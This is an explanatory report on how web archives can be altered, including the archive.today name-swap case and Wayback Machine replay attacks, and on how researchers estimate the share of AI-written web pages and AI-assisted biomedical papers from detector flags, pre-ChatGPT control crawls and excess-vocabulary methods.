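An attacker may not need access to an archive to change what its pages show. In 2011 the Reuters website used material from another domain, projecthaile.com, and the Wayback Machine's capture of the site still requested material from that domain when someone opened it. By 2017 nobody owned the domain. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History*, bought it and used it to replace headlines and pictures in the 2011 page for everyone who viewed it. The attack, which they then switched off, did not alter the stored capture.

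Lerner's dissertation reports that 74% of captures of the 500 most popular websites over 20 years had a weakness that would have let someone take complete control of what visitors saw. The figure was 65% in a sample from the top million sites. Lerner also looked at 991 legal documents and found vulnerable captures from 37 of the domains cited in them. These figures show how often an attack was possible, but Lerner knew of no malicious use, and in most cases only the owner of one particular domain could have carried out the attack. After the researchers reported the problem, the Wayback Machine began instructing browsers not to load material from outside the archive.

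That rule did not stop site owners from tampering with captures of their own sites. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight archiving services on websites they had built. On seven of them, including the Wayback Machine, they could change what a capture showed after the archive had made it, though on one only in a secondary viewing mode. One method was to put a script in the page that requests a file from the archive as it stood in 2050. No such capture exists, so the archive supplies the latest one it has. The owner can then change the old page at any time by having the archive save a new version of the file. On all eight services, an owner could also use a simpler method to make the archived page differ from the one ordinary visitors saw.

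Attacks that change a capture later work only if the page's owner planted code in the page before it was archived. They are a minor threat to a random sample of pages from 2019, but a larger one to a single disputed page whose owner has a reason to change the record. Archive.today was the only service that resisted these attacks. It strips scripts from the pages it saves, though its operator could still edit those pages.

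### The archive.today alterations

Researchers had warned about dishonest archive operators years earlier. For *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017), WS-DL, a research group at Old Dominion University, set up a demonstration archive. It captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July 2017 and showed an altered version by October.

The real case began with a personal dispute. Archive.today saves pages when users ask it to, and its operator is anonymous. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio wrote a post trying to identify the operator. In January 2026, archive.today began making its visitors' browsers send repeated requests to Patokallio's blog to overload it. The English Wikipedia had long used archive.today as a backup for sources that might disappear. On 7 February, its editors opened a discussion about whether to stop linking to the site.

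*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that evidence emerged on 18 February that the operator had also altered archived pages. Wikipedia editors had noticed a different name in copies of a third party's blog post. *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that the altered copies replaced the name "Nora" with Patokallio's, which made it look as if he had written comments there. The name was later changed back, but one of the editors had already posted links to archived copies of the altered pages, so the evidence did not depend on archive.today.

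The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to remove every link to the site. More than 695,000 such links appeared on about 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Editors began replacing them with the original page, a copy in another archive, or a source that needs no web archive, such as a printed newspaper. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% could not be replaced, which would be about 104,000 links.

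One editor objected that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering, and that this was the only known case. A few altered pages in one feud don't suggest that the rest of the collection is false, but outsiders have no good way to check it. Archive.today doesn't store its pages as WARC files or offer raw versions, so anyone using a page that exists nowhere else has to trust the operator.

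How much the alterations matter depends on how the page is used. They would hardly affect a control sample, because changing one name doesn't turn a blog post into AI-written text. But an auditor using the same page as an answer key would have been wrong about who wrote the comments.

### Independent copies

An honest archive can also have trouble defending its records. In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid, who had been criticised for old posts on her blog, claimed that someone had tampered with the blog or with the Internet Archive's copies of it. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues note that the archive's case would have been stronger if an independent service could have confirmed that the posts had not changed.

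The best remedy is a second copy under separate control. If the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress each captured a page in 2019 and the wording agrees, anyone falsifying the page later would have to change both copies. A second copy also keeps the page available if one archive closes.

This works only if the copies are independent. The Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt holds a copy of part of the Internet Archive's collection. That copy could reveal a later change to the Internet Archive's version, but it would repeat any mistake the Internet Archive's crawler made. People also use the Wayback Machine to save pages from archive.today. Such a capture shows what archive.today displayed that day, but it is no evidence that the original website ever showed the same content.

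Comparing the words is better than comparing the hashes, since two archives rarely replay a page in exactly the same form. Different wording does not prove tampering, because the site may have changed between the two captures or sent different versions to visitors in different countries. A third copy or a hash from the time can help settle which version is right. Some libraries use software called LOCKSS, which regularly and automatically compares the copies that different libraries hold and repairs any that differ from the majority.

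When checking every page in a large sample is impractical, a random check can estimate an upper limit on the share that has been altered. Suppose a researcher draws 300 pages at random from a 2019 collection, looks each one up in a second archive, and finds the same text every time. If 1% of the pages had been altered, the chance of 300 matches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the altered share is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to pages that both archives hold, which tend to be better known.

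## How do old crawls show how much of the newer web is AI-written?

Researchers estimate how much of the web is AI-written by running a detector over a sample of pages, counting the pages it flags, and correcting for its errors. Crawls from before generative AI let them measure how often the detector mistakenly flags human-written web pages.

### From flag rate to true share

Let p be the true share of pages that are AI-written, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The detector flags a fraction s of the AI-written pages and a fraction f of the human-written ones, so the total share it flags, r, is

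r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction from the earlier example in general form:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The formula comes from disease testing, where it converts the results of an imperfect test into an estimate of how many people have had an infection. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 27% of a set of English pages. The true AI-written share is (27 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. The flag rate is too low because the detector's misses outnumber its false alarms. With these error rates, the two cancel out when about 14% of pages are AI-written, so the flag rate is too high below that share and too low above it. Uncorrected flag rates therefore understate growth, and a rise from 0% to 33% would appear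 as a rise from 4.5% to 27%.

The estimated AI-written share depends on both error rates. From the same flags, a researcher would get about 36% by assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, or 26% by assuming a sensitivity of 89.9%. Visokay and colleagues had two sensitivity figures for their main detector, 89.9% and 72.5%. The higher one included a set of test texts from the same collection that the detector's developer had used to train it, so they excluded that set and used the lower figure.

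The formula is unreliable when the false-positive rate is close to the flag rate. The same detector flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. If it flagged the same percentage today, the formula would give an AI-written share of zero, and any lower flag rate would give a negative share, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to correct an automated judge of whether two review comments are similar, and replaces negative results with zero.

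That study measured its judge's false-positive rate on only 94 pairs of comments. The judge got three wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. An old crawl can supply a million pages, enough to make this chance error negligible, but the old pages may not be similar enough to the new ones.

### Why test on old web pages?

Developers usually test detectors on tidy collections of essays, news articles and reviews, which are easier to classify than web pages. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of the human-written English texts in one such collection. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, so the sites' standard layouts and repeated phrases probably caused them.

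*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) examines individual false alarms in a control sample of 10,000 English-language websites from an October 2014 Common Crawl snapshot. Its method, which judges a whole site from 15 of its pages, wrongly classified only about 0.12% of the sites as mostly AI-written. When He and Govindan inspected 20 of these sites, one was htmlbible.com, which hosts the text of the Bible. Their detector, Binoculars, looks for text that language models can predict unusually well, and models predict the Bible very well because it appears so often in their training data. Another was a Hewlett-Packard shopping site where the software had treated legal disclaimers as the main text.

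Such low false-positive rates are necessary when AI-written text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI-written. A detector that found all of them but had a 1% false-positive rate would still be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged.

False-positive rates also vary between parts of the web. On English-only control pages, the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars flagged 3.0% of .com pages and 4.9% of .edu pages. Using one false-positive rate for the whole web would therefore create false differences between company and university sites.

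A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But the false-positive rate of one of them, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. Researchers therefore can't correct a count of AI-written text with a false-positive rate measured under a different definition.

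### Five million pages from 2019 to 2026

The most thorough estimate, published by Visokay and colleagues in October 2026, covers 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 web domains in 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. The first 30 snapshots are the controls.

The researchers drew up to 20,000 domains from each snapshot and picked pages at random within each domain. They sorted the domains into six groups by centrality. A domain is more central if many other domains link to it, especially central ones. The most central group contains only about 900 domains per snapshot, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the researchers included them all because a simple random sample would have caught very few. Detectors are unreliable on short passages, so the researchers left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which removed 42%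 of all captures.

The researchers scored the pages with two detectors. The main one was an open version of Pangram, a language model that its developer trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. The other was Binoculars, which they ran only on pages containing some English. The two work so differently that they should rarely make the same mistake. Out of 1.77 million control pages, they flagged 5,278 in common, very close to the 5,422 expected by chance.

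To check the control snapshots, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 of the pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This is good evidence against ChatGPT-like text in the old crawls, but weaker evidence against text from GPT-3. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier commercial version, Pangram v3, could not detect text from two of OpenAI's older models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. Pangram 4 may also miss such text, so a few of the open version's flags on old pages could be correct.

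To turn the detectors' flags into an estimate, Visokay and colleagues grouped the pages by language, length, centrality and type of domain, with groups such as long English pages on .com domains in the least central part of the web. They then used a statistical model to estimate the true share of AI-written pages in each group together with the detectors' error rates. It estimated the false-positive rates mainly from the control snapshots and the sensitivities mainly from labelled AI text. The researchers then weighted each group by the number of such pages in the snapshot to correct for their deliberate over-sampling of central domains.

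The result for August 2026 is 23.6%, and the model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 22.9% and 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It differs greatly between kinds of page:

| Pages | AI-written share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
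| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

Some of these differences could arise because the groups contain different kinds of page. Pages on .com domains, for example, are more often in English. When the researchers adjusted the figures to give every type of domain the same mix of language, length and centrality, the gap between .com and .gov fell from 23.6 to 18.9 points. The same adjustment changed almost nothing for the most and least central domains. The adjusted .gov figure is unreliable because most of the combinations in the common mix don't occur among the .gov pages, so the researchers had to rely on the model's estimates for them.

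The two least central groups contain the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. They account for 79% of the growth since December 2021 and hold 71% of the pages. AI-written text has therefore spread fastest on sites that few others link to. Someone who mostly reads large, well-known websites will see a smaller share of it than the overall figure.

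### Why published estimates run from 10% to 50%

Other studies from 2026 give very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in a July 2026 crawl. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite, puts the share among new articles at 50%. The figures differ mostly because Pew measured pages in a crawl, while Graphite measured only new articles.

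| Study | Pages or sites counted | Detector errors corrected? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites newly archived by mid-2025, one page each | No | 35% |
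| He and Govindan | English sites first seen in early 2026, if mostly AI-written | No | 21% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026, if mostly AI-written | No | 50% |

The age of the pages has the largest effect on the estimate. A crawl from July 2026 contains many pages that people wrote in 2012 and haven't changed since. Pew Research Center's estimate of the AI-written share rises from 10% to 35% when it excludes pages from before ChatGPT's release. However, few pages have a date in their code, and Pew warns that the dated ones are not a random sample. News stories and blog posts usually have a date, whereas a plumber's home page often doesn't.

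Dolezal and colleagues sampled new pages from the Wayback Machine. For each month, they took addresses that the archive had first captured that month, at most one per site, and read the oldest capture. A site with 20,000 generated articles therefore counts the same as a site with a single essay. The text may also be older than its first capture. An essay from 2009 that a crawler first found in 2025 counts as new, which would make the estimated AI share of new writing too low.

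The studies also draw the line at different amounts of AI involvement. Dolezal and colleagues count AI-assisted text, while Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written, except that with one detector it also counts articles labeled "mixed." Axios cautions in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that many articles are now neither purely human nor purely AI. He and Govindan have the strictest rule, counting a site only if most of its text comes from a language model. They could classify only about 9% of the sites they sampled, because the others had too few pages of continuous English prose.

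Detector errors explain less of the disagreement. Graphite measured false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% for its three commercial detectors and found that they missed less than 2% of AI-written articles on average. Correcting for these errors would change its latest estimate by less than half a percentage point. Pew Research Center reports that its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector also missed half of all AI-written pages, correcting for both errors would raise Pew's 10% figure only to about 18%.

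The corrected figure for English-only pages in the Visokay and colleagues study is 32.8%, compared with Pew's 10%, although both studies used the open Pangram model on Common Crawl pages of all ages. Pew kept short pages and ran the detector on each page's whole text, including menus, while Visokay and colleagues dropped short pages and extracted the main text. They calculate that with Pew's choices their detector would have flagged about 13% to 19% of pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it. Pew's higher threshold for calling a page AI-written may account for the rest of the gap, since its detector flagged about 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% of the English-only ones in the other study. The false-positive rate evidently depends on how researchers extract the text and where they set the threshold, so one team can't use another's rate.

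The studies agree more closely on where AI-written text appears. Both find it about twice as common on .com pages as on .org pages, and rarest on .edu and .gov. Pew's exact figure for .gov is uncertain because it found signs of AI on only about five of 669 pages (0.76%) in the first half of 2026.

Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over roughly the same period. Both could be right, because if half of all new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web keeps rising as they accumulate. A constant share of new pages wouldn't by itself make that rise accelerate, but the AI-written share of other kinds of page, such as shop descriptions and company home pages, may be rising toward that of articles.

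The studies are also not fully independent, because they all used Pangram's detectors. Pangram supplied all the flags for Pew and for Dolezal and colleagues, nearly all the useful ones for Visokay and colleagues, and a third of the verdicts for Graphite. A flaw in its detectors would affect all four studies. The best evidence against such a flaw is that GPTZero and Copyleaks, Graphite's other two detectors, show a similar trend.

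### Could the false-positive rate have changed?

A control sample from 2019 shows only how often the detector wrongly flags pages from that year. Website designs have changed since then, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have begun to write like it. If the detector now wrongly flags human writing more often, those errors account for part of the apparent growth in AI-written text.

Visokay and colleagues tested how much their estimate depends on assumptions about the detectors' error rates. Their main model lets these rates change only once, after the last control snapshot. Fourteen variations that also allowed this change and let the AI-written share vary over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version that kept the error rates at their original values gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

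In the more troubling test, the researchers used a small part of the data and let the false-positive rate drift a little with every snapshot. The estimates ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and this version fitted about equally well. There are no control pages after 2021, so a rise in flags can mean either more AI-written text or more false alarms, and it's impossible to tell which from the flags alone. The low estimates are hard to believe, since they would mean AI-written text became less common in the most recent snapshots. But the official range of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow, because it rests on the assumption that the error rates changed only once.

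The second detector, Binoculars, did not help much. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, although it had caught 34% to 73% of AI-written text in benchmark tests. Either Binoculars is much worse on real web pages, or many of Pangram's flags are false alarms. The first explanation is more likely under the model. Running Pangram 4 on pages from 2026 would have been a good check, but the researchers used it only on control pages and benchmark texts. Pew ran Pangram 3.3, an earlier commercial version, on 62,370 pages from seven crawls. The totals were reasonably close to open Pangram's, which suggests that false alarms are not the main reason for the increase.

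Another way to address the problem is to compare each website with its own past, because a site's layout and subject often stay much the same. Researchers He and Govindan took 34,172 sites that had at least four pages dated before ChatGPT's release and four dated after it. On 4,774 of them, or 14.0%, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites showed such a difference. Changes in human style could explain some of the shift, but they probably wouldn't affect a seventh of the sites while most others stayed the same. One of the sites, about employee benefits, kept the same author name and topics while its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

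The dates in this comparison came from the pages themselves, so some may be wrong even though the researchers discarded obvious errors, such as dates later than the capture. Graphite's control sample has the same weakness. Its 15,700 articles have publication dates from January 2020 to November 2022, but Graphite lists their source as a Common Crawl collection from March 2026. If a site had rewritten some of those articles with AI and left the dates unchanged, Graphite would have counted correct AI detections as false positives. Using a capture from 2022 would avoid this.

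The direct solution is to run the detector on new writing by people known not to have used AI, but archives can't supply that writing.

### Labelled AI text goes out of date

Researchers need labelled AI text to measure sensitivity, and that text goes out of date quickly. He and Govindan used Wix, a commercial website builder, to generate 45 sites in April 2025, and their method missed about 2% of them. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled the builder, they used it to generate 67 more, and the method recognised none. It also missed every site they made with Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and three of OpenAI's recent GPT models.

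They therefore describe their 21% for early 2026 as a lower bound. The share peaked at 25.0% among sites first seen in the first half of 2025, then dipped in the second half, and they suspect that the detector was missing text from newer models. An ageing detector can thus make AI-written text seem to decline. In the example with 27% of pages flagged, if sensitivity had dropped from 72.5% to 50%, the share of pages that were AI-written would be 49% instead of 33%.

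Some detectors are better, such as Pangram's commercial model, which correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test by He and Govindan, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But the test cost about $100, and they estimate that classifying 100,000 sites this way would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Large studies therefore tend to use the detectors that are least accurate on text from new models, or to test the better ones only on a small sample.

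Much of the labelled text that Visokay and colleagues used to measure sensitivity came from AI models of around 2023. Using a statistical model, they inferred that open Pangram's sensitivity on English pages had since fallen, but this inference relied on assumptions about how large such a change was likely to be. Control pages stay useful for longer, because a page captured in 2019 is still human-written however good AI models become.

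### Weak detection outside English

The estimates are much less certain for languages other than English. Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of AI-written texts in eight of these languages. Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the same texts, so many of those that open Pangram missed were detectable. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample were in languages that none of the test collections covered, including French, Spanish and Japanese.

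When a detector's sensitivity is low, the correction divides by a small number, so small errors can change the result a lot. Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false-positive rate of 2%. The true share is 23% if its sensitivity is 36.3%, but under 12% if its sensitivity is 70.8%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages without English are AI-written, and reasonable changes to their model give estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%. For English-only pages, the estimates range only from 32.2% to 33.6%. English-only pages had the higher share in every version of the model, so that finding is fairly safe, but the size of the gap is less certain.

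Binoculars is no substitute. In a test on 18 languages, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) found that it and several similar detectors mostly failed on scripts such as Chinese, Arabic and Greek, and also did badly on Czech and Polish. The paper introduces a competing detector, but Dolezal and colleagues also found that Binoculars could not separate human from AI writing in Japanese. One reason is that the language models behind these detectors break such scripts into many small fragments, which makes their estimates of a text's predictability unstable.

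### AI-written text is not necessarily false

These percentages don't measure how much of the web is wrong, which Dolezal and colleagues studied separately. They used a language model to extract up to five factual claims, such as dates and statistics, from each website, and had 50 people check claims against reliable sources. The share of refuted claims was not significantly higher in months with more AI-written text. The correlation was −0.19, a slight tendency toward fewer refuted claims, but a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

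The test could easily have missed a real effect. Each checker assessed five articles, so together they covered at most 250, about seven or eight for each of the 33 months. The analysis also compared whole months instead of comparing AI-written pages with human ones. A claim counted as an error only if a checker found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure company would more likely have been marked "not enough evidence".

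The study did find that AI-written and AI-assisted sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than other sites did, and that their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. Someone looking up a train timetable would have no reason to exclude such pages if the times were right, but a linguist studying how people write would want to exclude them even if every fact on them were correct.

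## How do older word frequencies reveal AI-assisted writing?

Researchers can also estimate AI use without a detector. Language models overuse certain words, so those words appear in more texts when many authors start using the models. Text from before generative AI shows how common each word was and whether its use was already growing. Researchers project that trend forward and attribute most of the excess to AI. The estimate applies only to the whole collection, since any one author may like the word.

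Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted their method from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The method needs no samples of AI text. Researchers who generate such samples have to guess which models and prompts authors use. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, mention two studies that used generated samples to estimate the AI-assisted share of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 18% and the other 35%.

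### The words that rose

Kobak and colleagues analyzed 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, calculating the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They predicted each word's 2024 share by extending a line through its 2021 and 2022 values. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential" was already common, so it grew less in proportion, but its share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

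Repeating the analysis for every year from 2013 shows how much vocabulary changes in an ordinary year. Before the pandemic, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. During the pandemic, up to 190 words a year had unusually high use, compared with 454 in 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words were related to its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words such as "delves", which an author can use on any topic, so a new disease can't explain their rise.

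### From a gap to a lower bound

Holzwarth and colleagues took those 379 style words as markers of AI assistance. They fitted a line to each word's monthly use from 2018 to 2022 and projected it to the end of 2025. For any one word, let q be the share of texts that contain it, p the projected share if people had written without AI, a the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and b the share of texts that are AI-assisted. The word then works like a detector with a false-positive rate of p (which stood for the true AI-written share in the earlier formula) and a sensitivity of a, so the correction for a detector's errors gives the AI-assisted share:

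b = (q − p) / (a − p)

Nobody can observe a directly, because authors rarely say which texts AI helped to write, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, so the true share is at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33% without AI, so AI added the word to at least 17% of abstracts. But AI must also have edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, and the 17% doesn't include them. Without AI, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word, and at least 17 out of every 67 of those gained it. The lower bound on the share of abstracts edited with AI is therefore 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

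### Why sets of words work better

A single word gives a weak lower bound on the share of AI-assisted texts because many of them don't contain it. Counting texts that contain at least one word from a set catches more of them. Suppose half of all papers are AI-assisted, and each of ten marker words appears in 10% of human-written papers and 35% of AI-assisted ones, independently of the others. One word gives a bound of 14%. At least one of the ten appears in 65% of human-written papers and 99% of AI-assisted ones, which raises the bound to 48%.

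Holzwarth and colleagues sorted their markers from rare to common and tried 19 cut-off points, each time using all the words rarer than the cut-off. A set of very rare words misses too many AI-assisted texts. The 200 rarest gave a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than the word "these" gave by itself. But if the set includes too many common words, nearly every human-written paper also contains at least one, which makes the result unstable. They therefore discarded any cut-off with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest remaining bound. That bound usually came from a set with at least one word in almost every paper, AI-assisted or not. Because a is then close to 1, they treat the bound as an estimate of the true share.

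### Nine in ten biomedical papers

They applied the method to 1,194,287 English papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. The estimated AI-assisted share of full papers was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and it reached 89% in December 2025. A paper counts as AI-assisted if a model helped to write or edit any part of it, so the share of the text that AI touched is much lower. The researchers also took random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, to compare sections fairly:

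| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper without abstract | 89% | 40% |

The large difference between the two figures for the methods section suggests that authors used AI on parts of it and wrote the rest themselves.

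The 2025 estimates, grouped by the country of the first author's institution, were highest for South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), and lowest for the United Kingdom (28%). Many authors outside English-speaking countries presumably use AI to improve their English. The British estimate is also less certain because it depends on a small rise in the share of British papers with at least one marker word, from 91% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use AI as often but be better at removing its odd word choices.

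The country differences reveal a weakness in the formula, which assumes that people who use AI would otherwise write like everyone else. For example, half of all authors might use a marker word in 20% of their papers without AI, and the other half in 60%. If only the first group uses AI, and it puts the word in every paper, then p is 40% and q is 80%. The formula gives 67%, although only half of the papers are AI-assisted. The 40-point gap between p and q would still be a valid lower bound. The real distortion is probably much smaller. With one fixed set of words, the estimate for all papers in 2025 was 68%, while the separate estimates for English-speaking and other countries average about 61% when weighted by number of papers. Some of that difference may come from changes in the mix of countries or from papers with no country listed.

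The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 100,000 texts a year and 500 marker words, which AI used 1.5 to 6 times as often as people did. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the truth for every AI-assisted share from 0% to 100%. This shows that the procedure for choosing words works under favourable conditions. It doesn't test the extrapolation of human word frequencies, because the simulation supplied them. The simulation also spread AI use evenly across authors and made each word appear independently of the others.

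### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Earlier studies that used only the gap estimated that 12% to 16% of papers in 2024 were AI-assisted, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 52% for full papers and 31% for abstracts. The formula, gap = b × (a − p), explains most of the difference. In the ten-word example, AI raises the chance that a paper contains a marker by 34 points, from 65% to 99%, but only half of the papers are AI-assisted, so the gap is 17 points. Adding more words eventually shrinks the gap, because human-written papers then contain a marker nearly as often as AI-assisted ones.

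Kobak and colleagues chose their word sets to make the gap as large as possible. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, and they reported the average, 13.5%, as a lower bound. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers in all fields for eight marker words. About 1.58 million papers from 2024 contained at least two of them, compared with the 849,000 Gray had projected. The surplus was 12.2% of the year's papers.

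Dividing Gray's gap by 1 − p would raise it only to about 14%. The division makes a large difference only when the set of words is so broad that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them. Gray also kept the projection deliberately cautious by assuming that use of the words would keep growing at the fastest yearly rate seen from 2017 to 2022.

The same difference appears in Korean. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) analysed 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. For 2026, the gap method gave a lower bound of 33.0%, and Holzwarth and colleagues' method gave 72.1%.

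### Checking for ordinary drift

Language changes without AI, so researchers need to know how much excess word use the method would find without it. A placebo test can measure this by running the method on a year before ChatGPT. Lee projected the 2018–2021 trends to 2022, and the largest excess among style words was 0.7 percentage points, for the verb "be", which appeared in 61.6% of abstracts instead of the projected 60.9%. An earlier run had found phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" at about 33 times their expected frequency. Lee removed them because they were section headings that some journals had started to use in abstracts.

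Lee also tested projections further into the future, and the false excess grew with the distance. The table compares it with the real results, counting only style words that appeared at least 1.5 times as often as projected:

| Year | Years after the baseline | Largest false excess in placebo tests (points) | Largest excess found (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
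| 2025 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 2026, January–August | 4 | 2.2 | 16.1 |

The 2026 excess comes from a verb meaning "suggest", which appeared in 21.4% of abstracts instead of the projected 5.3%. Ordinary drift is very unlikely to explain that difference. In the four-year placebo test, the false excess reached 6.3 points without the 1.5-fold requirement. That test was probably harsher than the real projection because its baseline had only two years of data instead of five.

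A placebo test can also show that a collection is unsuitable. Lee ran one on 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts and found a false excess of 9.1 points in 2022, partly because the mix of journals had changed. The largest excess in 2025 was only 3.7 points, so Lee gave no estimate for Vietnamese.

The database Gray searched might have held more full text in later years, which would make any word seem to become more common. Gray therefore used "red", "blue" and "yellow" as control words, since there is no obvious reason why AI would overuse them. The number of papers with at least one of these words exceeded the projection by 0.6% of the year's total, compared with 5.9% to 11.2% for the groups of marker words.

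Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tested whether scientific prose changed faster after November 2022. They analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints (papers shared before peer review) in AI, statistics, biology and medicine. They used interrupted time-series analysis, which fits a trend whose level and slope can change at a chosen date. After November 2022, the use of "across" and the em dash grew faster in all four fields, and words became longer. The use of "delve" rose sharply and then fell back.

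Hubarava and Ineichen then moved the date to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, though the medical collection started too late for any of these but 2021. The earlier dates often gave changes in the same direction, so some of the drift may have begun before ChatGPT. If these tests still included the months after November 2022, however, they counted part of the later change as early drift. November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was word length in statistics, where January 2021 gave a larger one. They do not claim that AI caused the changes, since machine translation and new editorial habits could have contributed.

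### The baseline gets less reliable every year

The main objection to Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate is that nobody knows how people would write today without AI. As with detectors, the estimate will be too high if people who read a lot of AI text have begun to write like it. Lee cites evidence that words ChatGPT uses often became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Other people may avoid words now known as signs of AI, which would make the estimate too low.

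Small errors in the projection change the estimate a lot when a set contains common words. The 68% estimate for 2025 papers used a fixed set of words that appeared in 95% of them, which implies a projection that about 84% would have contained those words without AI. If the true share without AI were 90%, the same calculation would give an estimate of 50%.

Holzwarth and colleagues accept that the projection becomes more doubtful with time, but argue that changes in people's own vocabulary are probably smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. That is close to the 77% estimate for 2025 papers, although the two figures need not match, because a paper with five authors counts as AI-assisted even if only one of them used AI.

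The reply is convincing for 2023 and 2024, when the rise was abrupt and people had had little time to absorb a new style, but it is weaker for later years. Vocabulary can also change quickly. Gray notes that several marker words suddenly became less common in March and April 2024, just as studies naming them appeared. Some of the writers who dropped these words were presumably editing AI text, so the drop isn't clear evidence of how quickly people change their vocabulary when they write without AI.

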